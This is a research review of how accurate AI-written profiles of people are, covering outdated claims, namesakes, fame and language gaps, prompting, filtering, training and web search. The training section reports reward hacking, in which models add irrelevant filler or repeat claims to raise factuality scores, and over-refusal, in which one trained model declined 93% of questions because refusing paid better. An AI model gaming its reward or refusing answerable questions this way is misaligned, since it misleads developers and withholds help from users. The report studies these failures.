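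Hossain and colleagues also trained a probe, but it mostly failed, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.66. The two results are compatible because the probes predict different things. Elbadry and colleagues' probe predicts whether something changed in the world after the cutoff, while Hossain and colleagues' probe predicts whether the model is favoring an older fact over a newer one it also holds. Such conflicts made up only 2% to 7% of their test records, which left few examples to learn from. Their probe also read the model's activity at the end of the question, before the model began to answer.

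The more successful probe doesn't fill that gap because it is designed to give low scores to anachronisms, which are outdated answers about facts that changed before the cutoff. A conflict would produce errors of this kind, and no method tested in either paper reliably finds them.

Both papers used open models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, so it isn't clear whether the results apply to the models behind the main chat services. Users of those services also couldn't run the probe, because it requires access to the model's internal activity.

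### Which claims age fastest

A checker can get part of the benefit from public records alone. Elbadry and colleagues compared their probe with a formula that uses only how often a post changed hands before the cutoff. If that happened r times a year on average, the estimated chance of another change within t years of the cutoff is

1 − e^(−rt)

For two invented posts, the formula gives these chances:

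| Post | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football coach, six changes in nine years | 28% | 49% | 74% |
| Agency head, two changes in ten years | 10% | 18% | 33% |

For posts with at least one earlier change, the formula had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.91 for the probe on the same questions. It worked best for coaches and heads of government and worst for company ownership. It assumes that a change is equally likely at any time, which is wrong for an elected office with a fixed term, and it can't rank posts that have never changed hands. But it beat every method based on confidence. In a simulation where a checker could look up only a fifth of the answers, the checker found 49% of the outdated facts when using the formula to choose which answers to look up, and 63% when using the probe.

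Turnover is harder to estimate for the private parts of a life, and some of those changes leave little public trace.

| Claim | What makes it out of date | Why a checker may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | The next birthday | It looks like a fixed fact. |
| Public office | An election, resignation or dismissal | Older pages outnumber newer ones. |
| Employer or job title | A new job | Old staff pages can stay online, and most moves aren't news. |
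| Legal proceedings | A verdict, an appeal or dropped charges | The outcome may get less coverage than the accusation. |
| Marital status | A wedding, a divorce or a spouse's death | Many people never announce it. |
| Living or dead | A death | The claim is often only implied by the present tense. |

Age goes out of date most predictably. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, about half of the ages that were correct in June will be wrong by December. Giving a birth year instead avoids the problem. Counts and superlatives, such as "author of four books" or "the youngest member of parliament", also go out of date, but not on a known date. Adding the years to a claim about an office or a job usually keeps it from going out of date. For example, "headed the agency from 2019" stays true after the person leaves, provided 2019 is correct.

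Deaths are rarer than job changes, but they affect more of the text. Statements such as "lives in", "teaches at" and "is married to" all become false at once. An automatic check may miss these errors, as Pęzik and colleagues illustrate with the boxer George Foreman, who died on March 21, 2025. If a model is asked when he died and replies that he is still alive, an LLM judge may give the answer a high score because it seems plausible. The judge has its own training cutoff, so it can be out of date on the same facts as the model it is checking.

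Outdated information is most serious for the person described when it concerns legal proceedings. "Varnholt is under investigation over her expenses" was true during the inquiry but became a false accusation once she was cleared. Newspaper reports that seem to confirm it are still online, and a web search can find them. Adding a date helps with a job title but much less here, since "In 2019, Varnholt was under investigation" still misleads readers by omitting that she was cleared. The checker has to look for how the case ended.

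## Whose profiles are least reliable?

Obscure people tend to get the least accurate profiles. The evidence for this is stronger than for any difference by language, country or gender. People who share a name with someone else face a separate risk, because a profile can include details from the other person's life.

### Fame and accuracy

For FActScore, Min and colleagues sorted people into five groups by how often Wikipedia mentions them or how many views their Wikipedia page gets, whichever number was higher. ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% for the most frequent group (at least 100,000 mentions or views) to 16% for the rarest (fewer than 100). PerplexityAI's precision fell by about half, even though it could search the web.

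The 16% comes from a small sample, since the 183 people were split into five bands of about 37 each and ChatGPT declined 14% of all requests. Gaps in Wikipedia also explain part of the drop, because they leave some true claims unsupported. If a tenth of the unsupported claims in the rarest band were true, the share Min and colleagues found in a small check against the wider web, ChatGPT's precision there would be about 24%, still far below 80%.

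Precision also fell towards the end of each biography. Min and colleagues suggest this happens because biographies open with facts that many texts repeat, such as nationality and profession, and because early mistakes lead to later ones.

Newer models still show a large gap on narrow questions. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked who wrote them. If a model names M authors correctly, adds H wrong names and leaves out U real authors, its error rate for that paper is

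error rate = (H + U) / (M + H + U)

When models named papers' authors, their average error rates exceeded 98% for rarely cited papers and fell below 37% for highly cited ones. All the papers date from 2019 or earlier, so the models' knowledge cutoffs can't explain the difference. The error rate counts both missing authors and wrongly added names, so a model that names two of a paper's three authors and one other person has an error rate of 2/4, or 50%.

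Most papers are closer to the bad end of that range. Zhong and colleagues drew their sample from 1.92 million papers with a median of seven citations, so models attribute many of an ordinary researcher's papers badly. However, Zhong and colleagues instructed the models to return only names, which left little room to decline. A model often has to give an answer when filling in a database field, though it can leave a paper out of a biography if the attribution is uncertain.

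Zhong and colleagues also gave models a multiple-choice version and concluded that most failures on obscure papers came from difficulty retrieving the authors, not from a lack of knowledge. I would be cautious about this conclusion for the least-cited papers.

These papers rarely appear in the two open training datasets that the researchers searched, so a model may sometimes pick the right option because the names suit the topic.

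Profiles of researchers show a similar pattern. In *Remembering Unequally*, Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025) asked three models to list the co-authors of 1,596 scholars from ten fields and eight world regions. They found that the models did about twice as well for highly cited scholars as for less-cited ones. The gap may be wider, because even the less-cited scholars had more than 100 citations, and Kalhor and Mashhadi discarded answers in which a model declined or gave a list with no basis in the records.

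*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined a GPT-4.1 version of GPTKB, the database of statements extracted from a language model, and found contrary evidence. Subjects further from the extraction's starting point were less likely to appear in Wikidata, but statements about them were no less accurate. About 75% of the statements checked were true. However, the model had supplied the subjects' names itself, so the audit didn't cover people it couldn't name.

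### People a model half knows

A model may decline to write about someone whose name it has never seen, but it is likely to guess if it recognises the name and lacks most of the details. The invented figures below show how this can make profiles of half-known people the least reliable.

| Person | Requests answered | Wrong claims among those made | Wrong claims per 100 facts requested |
|---|---|---|---|
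| Famous | 100% | 3% | 3 |
| Half-known | 90% | 30% | 27 |
| Unknown | 20% | 70% | 14 |

The unknown person has the lowest precision, but the half-known person has almost twice as many wrong entries. FActScore would not show this because it leaves out refusals. The pattern also depends on the model. InstructGPT hardly ever refused, and with a model like that, unknown people would have both the lowest precision and the most wrong entries.

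Fame also affects what kind of mistake a model makes. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted answers from a small model, LLaMA-3-8B, by the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page. It also divided the wrong answers into those that drew on something the model had learned about the subject and those that didn't. An example of an error that draws on learned information would be naming the university where a scientist taught as the one where she studied.

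| Subjects | Correct | Wrong, based on a real association | Wrong, with no such basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most viewed | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The most-viewed subjects had about half as many errors, but 29% of those errors involved something with a real connection to the subject, compared with about 1% for the least-viewed subjects. Such errors are probably harder for a reader to notice. For example, a profile may name the wrong university, but one that the scientist does have a connection to.

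Evidence conflicts on whether models confuse people with someone more famous. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), ChatGPT's wrong answers tended to be more popular than the right ones. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models chose between two scientists and made fewer errors when the wrong one was more famous. One GPT model at a high reasoning setting erred in 8.2% of those cases and 13.5% of the others. The results may conflict because of the question format, since a model that has to produce a name itself can fall back on a common one. Both studies suggest that associations matter more than fame alone. In the first, the best predictor of a correct answer was how often the two names in a fact appeared together in text.

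### Two people with one name

Chiang and Lee picked the shared names in their test set, AmbigBio, at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. For each name, they gave the models the five closest passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and told them to use nothing else.

Suppose a model does this for Ilse Varnholt, the invented hydrologist, who shares her name with an Olympic rower. It writes: "Ilse Varnholt, born in 1968, rowed at the 1992 Olympics and later coached a university crew. She then became a hydrologist, sat in the regional parliament from 2011 to 2019 and ran the regional water agency until March 2026. She published a memoir in 2021 and won the Tolvane Medal in 2014."

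| Claim | True of the hydrologist | True of the rower |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1968 | No | Yes |
| Rowed at the 1992 Olympics | No | Yes |
| Coached a university crew | No | Yes |
| Is a hydrologist | Yes | No |
| Sat in parliament from 2011 to 2019 | Yes | No |
| Ran the water agency until March 2026 | Yes | No |
| Published a memoir in 2021 | Yes | No |
| Won the Tolvane Medal in 2014 | No | No |

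If both women have complete Wikipedia articles, seven of the eight claims have support somewhere, and the FActScore is 87.5%. Nothing in the prose looks odd, since athletes do become scientists and politicians. Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, changes how the checker uses the source:

1. Split the profile into claims.
2. Group the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person.
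3. For each group, find the person in the reference source who fits it best.
4. Check every claim in the group against that person's page alone.

For a profile with N claims,

D-FActScore = (claims supported by the page matched to their group) / N

Here all eight claims form one group, the hydrologist is the best match, and the score falls to 4/8, or 50%. If the profile had said that two women were called Ilse Varnholt and described each separately, the claims would form two groups and the score would return to 87.5%.

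Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models, all now old.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Biographies a reader would see | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore because it copied more from the passages, which kept its individual claims accurate. It scored lower on D-FActScore because it was worse at telling people with the same name apart. In a larger automatic test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored less than three points higher than the 13-billion one. Being the best-known person with a name didn't help much either. When a model wrote about only one of several namesakes in the passages, it chose the one with the most page views in only 45% to 55% of cases.

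These figures come from names chosen for their ambiguity and from models given retrieved passages, so they don't show how often current models merge people from memory. D-FActScore also depends on the right person having a Wikipedia article. If only the rower had one, the checker would match the profile to her and score it 3/8, and the three claims it marked correct would all be false of the hydrologist.

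A model can confuse two people just because their names are similar. When asked for a biography of John Estes, PerplexityAI described William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. A small model that Amatya and colleagues retrained gave little information about Rangi Te Kanawa and then described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa. Even Min and colleagues' fact-checkers disagreed over some claims because there was both a Carlos Alfonso and a Carlos J. Alfonso.

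### Language, country and gender

Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (*Multi-FAct*, 2024) asked language models, in nine languages, for biographies of the people who led each country in 2015. They translated the biographies into English and checked them against English Wikipedia. The table gives the factual precision of three OpenAI models in seven of the languages.

| Language of the biography | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
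|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 62% | 58% |
| Spanish | 57% | 63% | 59% |
| Swahili | 59% | 62% | 65% |
| Bengali | 12% | 58% | 58% |
| Arabic | 24% | 53% | 51% |
| Chinese | 40% | 49% | 53% |
| Korean | 18% | 48% | 52% |

The gap in precision between English and Korean shrank from 39 points to six. But the English biographies contained more correct facts, a difference that precision doesn't measure. GPT-4's Bengali biographies were nearly as precise as its English ones but shorter.

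The leader's continent affected scores less than the language of the biography. GPT-4's English biographies scored between 61% and 63% for every continent, although leaders from the Americas scored highest in six of the nine languages. Heads of state are among the best-documented people in any country, so these results are weak evidence about regional legislators or local officials.

In *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) tested open models in 19 languages and also found lower precision in languages with less text online. Their 485 subjects all had Wikipedia pages in every one of those languages, so they too were unusually famous. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) suggests why such gaps arise. How well the model in that study learned a fact depended mainly on how often the fact appeared in training, whatever the language.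 Some rare facts carried over from English, mostly facts involving names.

Another dataset, *HalluVerse25* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin, 2025), tests how well models identify errors in biographical sentences in English, Arabic and Turkish. GPT-4 inserted errors into true sentences, and models then saw both versions and had to name the type of error. Phi-4 was right 69% of the time in Arabic, 66% in English and 61% in Turkish. These scores don't show how often a model makes mistakes when it writes a profile in each language. A four-language successor, *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), also tests detection and still finds gaps between languages in recent models.

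The evidence on gender is thin and mixed. An earlier study by Kalhor and Mashhadi found no gender bias in generated co-author lists, though the lists were more accurate for researchers in the Asian and White groups. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that invented references in scientific papers disproportionately credit men and scholars who are already prominent. Both findings can be true, since a model may list men's and women's real co-authors equally accurately and still credit men more often when it invents a paper. The second finding also means that famous researchers' profiles may include false publications.

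Regional results for scholars are hard to interpret too. Kalhor and Mashhadi found no significant gap between highly cited and less-cited researchers in Sub-Saharan Africa with DeepSeek R1, or in North Africa with Mixtral. They take this as a sign of more balanced representation, but a model that did equally badly on both groups would also show no gap.

Recent audits of politicians' profiles mostly concern slant. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used a panel of language models to rate 1,394 pairs of articles on politicians. Both encyclopedias were favourable to their subjects overall. Grokipedia was more so, and it favoured economically right-wing politicians. The GPTKB audit counted positive and negative statements and found little difference between left and right in Germany. Neither result shows whose profiles contain more false claims.

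### Gaps in the model or gaps in the source?

When a person has no Wikipedia article, models have less text to learn from and checkers have less to check against, so a low score can reflect either problem. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies from a small model against Wikipedia instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell from 35% to 14%.

Wikipedia's coverage is thinner still in many other languages. When Abdaljalil and colleagues looked up 500 people, 324 had an English article of at least 20 sentences, but only 214 had an Arabic one. Shafayat and colleagues chose people with long Korean articles, but even these averaged about 1,500 words in translation, compared with 5,100 for the English articles on the same people. Shorter reference articles produced larger scoring errors. Combining articles from several languages reduced the errors, but Chataigner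 and colleagues found that Wikipedia's language editions often differ. A Korean profile can therefore match Korean Wikipedia and still fail a check against the English edition.

Specialist databases have the same problem. For the scholars in Kalhor and Mashhadi's study, Google Scholar listed an average of 15 co-authors each, while OpenAlex, another bibliographic database, listed 172. On average, only 8% of the names in the two lists combined appeared in both. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) had a model reconstruct database records for 1,527 philosophers and counted every value missing from both Wikidata and DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia, as a hallucination. The rate was 40.4% for citizenship and 89.6% for influences. The rate for influences probably far overstates the share of false claims, because no database lists everyone who influenced a philosopher.

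Recording contradicted claims separately from those the source doesn't mention helps to distinguish the model's errors from gaps in the source. Saeed and Razniewski do this in their encyclopedia, and warn that a verdict of "insufficient" evidence doesn't mean a claim is false. Shafayat and colleagues checked biographies of the same leaders against the same English articles, so most of the gap between Korean and English probably comes from the model. FActScore's bands, however, contain different people with different amounts of coverage, so the drop from 80% to 16% can't be attributed to the model alone.

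## Can a better prompt or further training make profiles reliable?

Many false claims in profiles are details that a model makes up, so an obvious remedy is to have it include fewer details. Users can ask for this in the prompt, software can delete doubtful claims afterwards, and developers can train the model to leave them out. Each approach reduces errors in some tests but usually removes true information as well. When independent researchers rebuilt five published training methods, most of the reported gains shrank or disappeared.

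### Asking for a shorter profile

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of the 183 people in the FActScore test at five lengths, from about 100 to about 500 words, changing nothing else in the request. An automatic checker looked for each claim on a Wikipedia page and, if the page didn't support it, ran one Google search. Factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500.

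Longer profiles also contain more claims, so the number of unsupported claims grows faster than these percentages. If a 500-word profile contains five times as many claims as a 100-word one, it contains between eight and nine times as many unsupported claims.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations. The first was that early errors cause later ones. They changed a fact in the opening sentence, for example Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had the model continue. Precision in the second sentence fell by only half a point, and precision across the rest of the biography rose slightly. However, little else in a biography depends on the exact birth date. A profile that opens with a namesake's occupation might well go on to describe the namesake's career, but the experiment didn't test this.

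The researchers also tested whether models become less accurate as the text they have already written gets longer. They had GPT-4o write a 200-word section on each person's career after a section of varying length on another topic. The career section's precision stayed between 92% and 93% regardless of the earlier section's length.

The third explanation, that the model runs out of facts it knows well, fitted best. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics, balanced so that both versions covered the same topics equally. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher when the model could change topic. For early life and personal life, it rose from 82.5% to 85.4%.

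The evidence is indirect and comes from one model. One of the paper's examples also fits poorly. GPT-4o's 200-word profile of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly dated his appointment as a chief justice to 2009, but its 100-word profile gave February 2010 as the start of his term. The model seems to have given a wrong date despite having the right one. Even so, asking for 100 words that cover several parts of a life is an easy way to avoid some errors.

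### Asking for confidence

Asking a model to include only what it is sure of is less dependable. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) told Mistral-7B, a small model, to write biographies using only information it was 80%, 90% or 100% confident in. They then counted how many of the 183 biographies reached that level of factual precision. They also trained a version of the model on biographies without the facts it was least confident about.

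| Precision required | No instruction | Instruction only | Instruction and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

The instruction alone didn't help. The drop in the 90% row is only three biographies, so it isn't evidence that the instruction did harm. Training helped, but more than three-quarters of the biographies still missed every target. The trained model met the strictest target most often, probably because it wrote very little when asked for certainty. Larger models may follow such instructions better. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined to answer more often when a question stated a penalty for errors, though still not often enough.

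Users can instead ask for a confidence score beside each claim. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and rate its confidence in each claim from 0 to 1. Wikipedia supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted five and didn't settle the other 12. The average confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the contradicted ones. One contradicted claim scored at least 0.90. Five errors are too few for a reliable estimate, but a reader who checked only low-scoring claims could miss some errors.

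The confidence scores also depend on how the user asks for them. In a separate test on trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for confidence, which moved the scores of between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8. Asking the original question again wasn't a good substitute, because DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three further attempts.

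*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) reports that showing a model a claim can affect the confidence it states. Its method has the model propose alternatives that contradict the claim and rate those too. If a model gives high confidence to both 1961 and 1962 as Ilse Varnholt's birth year, the method lowers both scores. The method improved calibration on biographies, but *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports that stated confidence is generally too high and that no single way of asking for it works well across models.

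A model can make a doubtful claim vaguer instead of deleting it. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, had models rewrite such claims, so that "born on July 24, 1897" might become "born in July 1897" or "born in the 1890s". Their program kept the most specific version that passed a confidence threshold. Across five models and two sets of requests, this improved on deletion by up to 36% on a combined measure of errors and retained information. A vague date is useful in a paragraph, though it can't fill a database field that requires an exact one.

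None of these approaches is designed to catch outdated claims, which a model may generate with high confidence. Putting a year in the question is more likely to help.

### Deleting claims to meet an error target

Conformal methods turn rough confidence scores into a guarantee by first measuring how the scores perform on profiles that somebody has already checked. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, the 2024 paper behind the hand-checked GPT-4 biographies, applied the idea to whole profiles:

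1. Have the model write profiles of a sample of people, and split them into claims.
2. Give each claim an uncertainty score.
3. Check the claims, and find how strict a threshold each profile would need for the filter to remove all its false claims.
4. Choose a threshold that is strict enough for the desired share of the profiles, and apply it to new ones.

If n is the number of checked profiles and α is the share of new profiles that may contain an error, then

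1 − α ≤ probability that every remaining claim is correct < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 99 checked profiles and a target of 80%, the probability that a new profile contains no false claims after filtering is between 80% and 81%. This holds no matter how poor the uncertainty scores are, because the method deletes more claims when the scores are worse. A profile with every claim deleted counts as correct.

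The guarantee applies only if the new cases and the checked ones could have come from the same random draw. A threshold set on heads of state therefore carries no guarantee for local officials, and one set in 2024 carries none that a job title is still right in 2026. "Correct" here means that the checker accepted the claim, so mistakes in the checking carry over.

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, tested the method on biographies and seven other kinds of text, such as descriptions of landmarks. They set one threshold for all eight kinds, with a target of 80%. They also tried an adaptive version, in which a small network adjusted the threshold to each request. These are the results for biographies:

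| Model and threshold | Biographies without false claims | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, single threshold | 81.4% | 82.5% |
| Mistral 7B, adaptive | 79.5% | 81.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B, single threshold | 75.4% | 79.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, adaptive | 79.8% | 82.6% |

With the single threshold, Gemma met the target on average across all eight kinds of text but missed it for biographies. The adaptive version largely corrected this. Within biographies, a threshold that works on average may likewise be too lenient for obscure people and too strict for famous ones.

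Across all eight kinds of text, the filter deleted between 81% and 82% of the correct claims, leaving only four or five claims per answer on average. It deleted only a slightly higher share of all claims, true and false together, so the uncertainty scores did little to separate true claims from false ones. The method met its target mainly by deleting most of the text, and it would keep more with better scores.

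In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) chose among complete profiles instead of editing them. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 20 biographies for each of 682 people, and GPT-4o gave every claim a confidence score. A biography's overall score is the product of its claims' scores. Ten claims at 0.98 each give 0.82, while thirty give 0.55, so a longer biography needs more confidence in each claim to reach the same overall score. The method picks at random from the biographies that pass a calibrated threshold, with "I don't know" always an option.

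The method met its error targets. The biographies it returned contained more claims than filtered ones, and GPT-5.4, acting as judge, rated them more complete and helpful. But the method also abstained more often, and GPT-5.4 rated the filtered biographies higher on average when abstentions were included.

Because abstentions count as correct, they also weaken the guarantee for anyone who reads only the finished profiles. If the target is 80% correct and the method abstains for 50 people out of 100, then 20 of the 50 profiles it returns (40%) could still contain false claims. On biographies, Emmenegger and colleagues found that the returned texts were slightly less likely to be entirely correct than filtered ones. A directory that uses such a method should therefore measure the error rate among the profiles it publishes.

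### Rewarding a model for supported claims

Training could in principle make these steps unnecessary by teaching the model to leave out doubtful claims itself. Typically, the model writes several answers to a request, software checks the claims in each answer and gives it a score, or reward, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model can keep writing new answers as it learns, which is called on-policy training, or learn from a fixed collection of better and worse answers, which is called offline training.

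The difficulty lies in choosing the reward. If it depends only on factual precision, the best strategy is to make one safe claim and stop. *Only Say What You Know* describes a method that therefore also rewards detail and relevance. With S supported claims out of T, the reward is

S / (T + 1) + a × ln(1 + S) + b × J

where J is a relevance score from an LLM judge, and a and b set the weight of the last two terms. The settings its developers released have a = 0 and b = 0.1, so the first term dominates. Nine supported claims out of ten earn 0.82 from that term, and 27 out of 30 earn 0.87, although precision is 90% in both cases. An answer that admits ignorance and makes no claims earns nothing from it.

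Other simple rewards have similar weaknesses. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, warns that a penalty based on the share of false claims invites reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. For example, a model can halve its error rate by repeating true claims until the answer is twice as long. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) instead uses a reward for answers that cover a list of points written for each question.

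### Five published methods, rebuilt

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five factuality training methods, first in settings close to the originals. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results. The table gives the main comparison for each method.

| Method | Published change | Change when rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography score 5.6 points above standard training | 2.6 points above |
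| FactAlign | F1@100 up 24.8 points | Down 2.6 points |
| KnowRL | SimpleQA accuracy from 1.9% to 4.6% | From 2.0% to 5.7%, using the released model |
| FactGRPO | Biography precision from 25.9% to 47.1% | From 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH, without its final search stage | Average precision up 1.2 points | Up 0.3 points |

Some of these failures are weak evidence about the original work. The FactGRPO run used only about a tenth of the published training steps, and the FactAlign run left out part of the training data. FactAlign's released model did score 2.7 points higher than the model it started from.

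KnowRL's accuracy score leaves out refusals, which makes its success look more impressive than it is. The released model declined 93% of 500 questions and answered two correctly, while the model it started from had answered nine correctly. The training reward helps explain why such a model might refuse so often. A correct answer scores 2 points, a wrong one −1, and a refusal 1. A model with probability p of being right can expect 3p − 1 points from answering, so refusing scores higher on average whenever p is below two-thirds. Four of the five training runs ended with refusal rates of 97% or more, but a run that followed the paper's full recipe did not.

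Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared them on biographies, general factual requests and two sets of short questions. The table below shows the biography results. Its last two columns leave out supported claims that don't address the request.

| Training | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1@20, relevant claims |
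|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

No method was significantly better than the original model on the standard scores for any of the four tests. After filtering for relevance, only two improvements on biographies were significant. One was FAITH's higher precision, which came from writing almost nothing. The other was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in F1, which was no longer significant when the researchers raised the expected number of claims from 20 to 23.

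On-policy and offline methods did about equally well. Most of the change came from the initial training on example answers, and the reward-based training that followed added little. Training on FAITH's example answers, which were short replies to quiz questions, cut the average biography from 274 words to three. KnowRL made biographies longer and less precise. The original model's answers scored higher on FLAME's own reward than those of the model FLAME had trained.

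FactGRPO's reward also gives credit for claims that are true but irrelevant. In an early run without the reward's relevance term, the model answered a request about a humorist called Shaolin by saying it had no information, then described the Shaolin Temple in China. The answer received a factuality score of 0.84. In the later run with the full reward, 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained such filler.

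Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, but their figures don't show that training made filler more common. Among the methods that wrote full biographies, the share of biographies with filler ranged from 36% to 46%, and FactGRPO had the lowest share. Its precision also fell less than the original model's when the researchers removed irrelevant claims. They did find that the reward rises with the amount of filler, so longer training could encourage it.

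### How much the measurement matters

Among the methods that wrote full answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the general requests. These drops are probably too large, because the filter also removed relevant claims. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, their judgment matched the filter's for 99% of the claims it had kept but only 55% of those it had removed.

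The same audit suggests that the precision scores are somewhat too low. The two researchers confirmed 97% of the automatic "supported" verdicts but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones.

The choice of reference source made a bigger difference than any training method that still produced full biographies. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search supported. Changing the source also changed the ranking. When claims were checked against Wikipedia, FactGRPO was significantly more precise than the original model, so the finding that no method helped depends partly on checking claims by web search.

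The results are also noisy. When the researchers ran the claim extractor twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists less than half the time. They trained each version only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

### Small models and commercial ones

However, *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reports that training models to reason about how certain they were of each claim improved claim accuracy on biographies by up to 39.9% without reducing recall. This method wasn't among the five that Amatya and colleagues rebuilt. It addresses a real weakness in simpler rewards, but the original papers on those five methods also reported gains.

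The common benchmark doesn't establish whether such training works in large commercial models. It used a model with 8 billion parameters and smaller training budgets than the original papers, and it trained only a small set of added weights, called adapters, instead of the whole model. The researchers rebuilt only FLAME at 70 billion parameters as well, and it still scored 2.6 points higher on biographies than standard training.

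The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 in OpenAI's biography test was far larger. But those are different models, and the published rates don't show how much of the gain came from factuality training, from better knowledge and from saying less. To separate these effects, a developer would have to test the same large model before and after factuality training, and publish the number of relevant claims and refusals along with the error rates.

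## Does web search solve the problem?

Web search can give a model information that its weights lack, whereas prompting and further training can only change how it uses the information already there. In OpenAI's biography test, browsing cut the rate of wrong claims by roughly three-quarters or more. But search also introduces new errors. A model may abandon a correct answer after reading an outdated page, and a link next to a false claim can make the claim look verified.

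### How a search-backed profile goes wrong

An assistant with web access goes through roughly six steps to profile Ilse Varnholt, the invented hydrologist, and each step can add an error.

1. The model decides whether to search. If it treats her job as an established fact, it answers from memory and misses her departure from the water agency in March 2026.
2. It chooses search terms. "Ilse Varnholt head of water agency" mostly finds pages from her years in the post, while her name alone also finds the Olympic rower.
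3. A search engine ranks the pages, and the model reads only some of them. An old page with many links to it may rank above a short notice about her departure.
4. The model reads the pages. It may take satire literally, or conclude that she has no doctorate because a page doesn't mention one.
5. It writes the profile, and may fill gaps from memory or change a figure or a quotation.
6. It adds citations, and may link to a page that doesn't contain the claim.

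Readers who open the links can catch a misreading or a misplaced citation. Errors caused by poor search terms or ranking are harder to notice, because a profile written from an outdated page will match the page it links to.

### What search repairs

Search is most useful for facts that changed after a model's training ended, as long as it finds a current page. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested how well models use such pages by asking about 87 changes in medical guidance. They gave six open models a short, up-to-date document for each question, with instructions to follow it if it conflicted with their training data. Without the documents, the models failed to give the right answer 186 times in total. Adding the documents fixed 184 of those failures and made no correct answer wrong.

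None of the questions was about a person, but a change of office is a similar kind of fact. It has an old answer, a new answer and usually a page announcing the change.

Search should also help with little-known people who have a good page, such as a CV on a university website, because the model can copy details like the year of a doctorate instead of guessing them. There is less evidence for this. In Min and colleagues' 2023 test, PerplexityAI, which searched the web, lost less precision on obscure people than ChatGPT did. However, these were different systems, and the fact-checkers used Wikipedia, which PerplexityAI could look up and copy. For someone with no good page, a search may return only passing mentions and namesakes.

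### When the page is out of date

Ahmed and colleagues mainly wanted to know how outdated pages affect a model that already has the right answer. They collected 317 cases in which the correct answer had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the rules of online platforms. For each case they wrote one document supporting the current answer and one supporting the answer that used to be correct, both drawn from dated official sources.

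The researchers first asked each question without a document and kept only the questions the model got right. They then added the outdated document and asked again. If a model got C questions right on its own, and F of those answers were no longer right after it read the document, then

flip rate = F / C

The rate excludes questions the model would have got wrong anyway, so it measures only the harm done by the document. The table shows the results for two small models on the medical questions.

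| What came with the outdated document | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Its year only | 30% | 37% |
| Its year and the label "most current" | 34% | 61% |
| Its year and an instruction to follow it | 66% | 75% |
| Its year, the label and the instruction | 66% | 76% |

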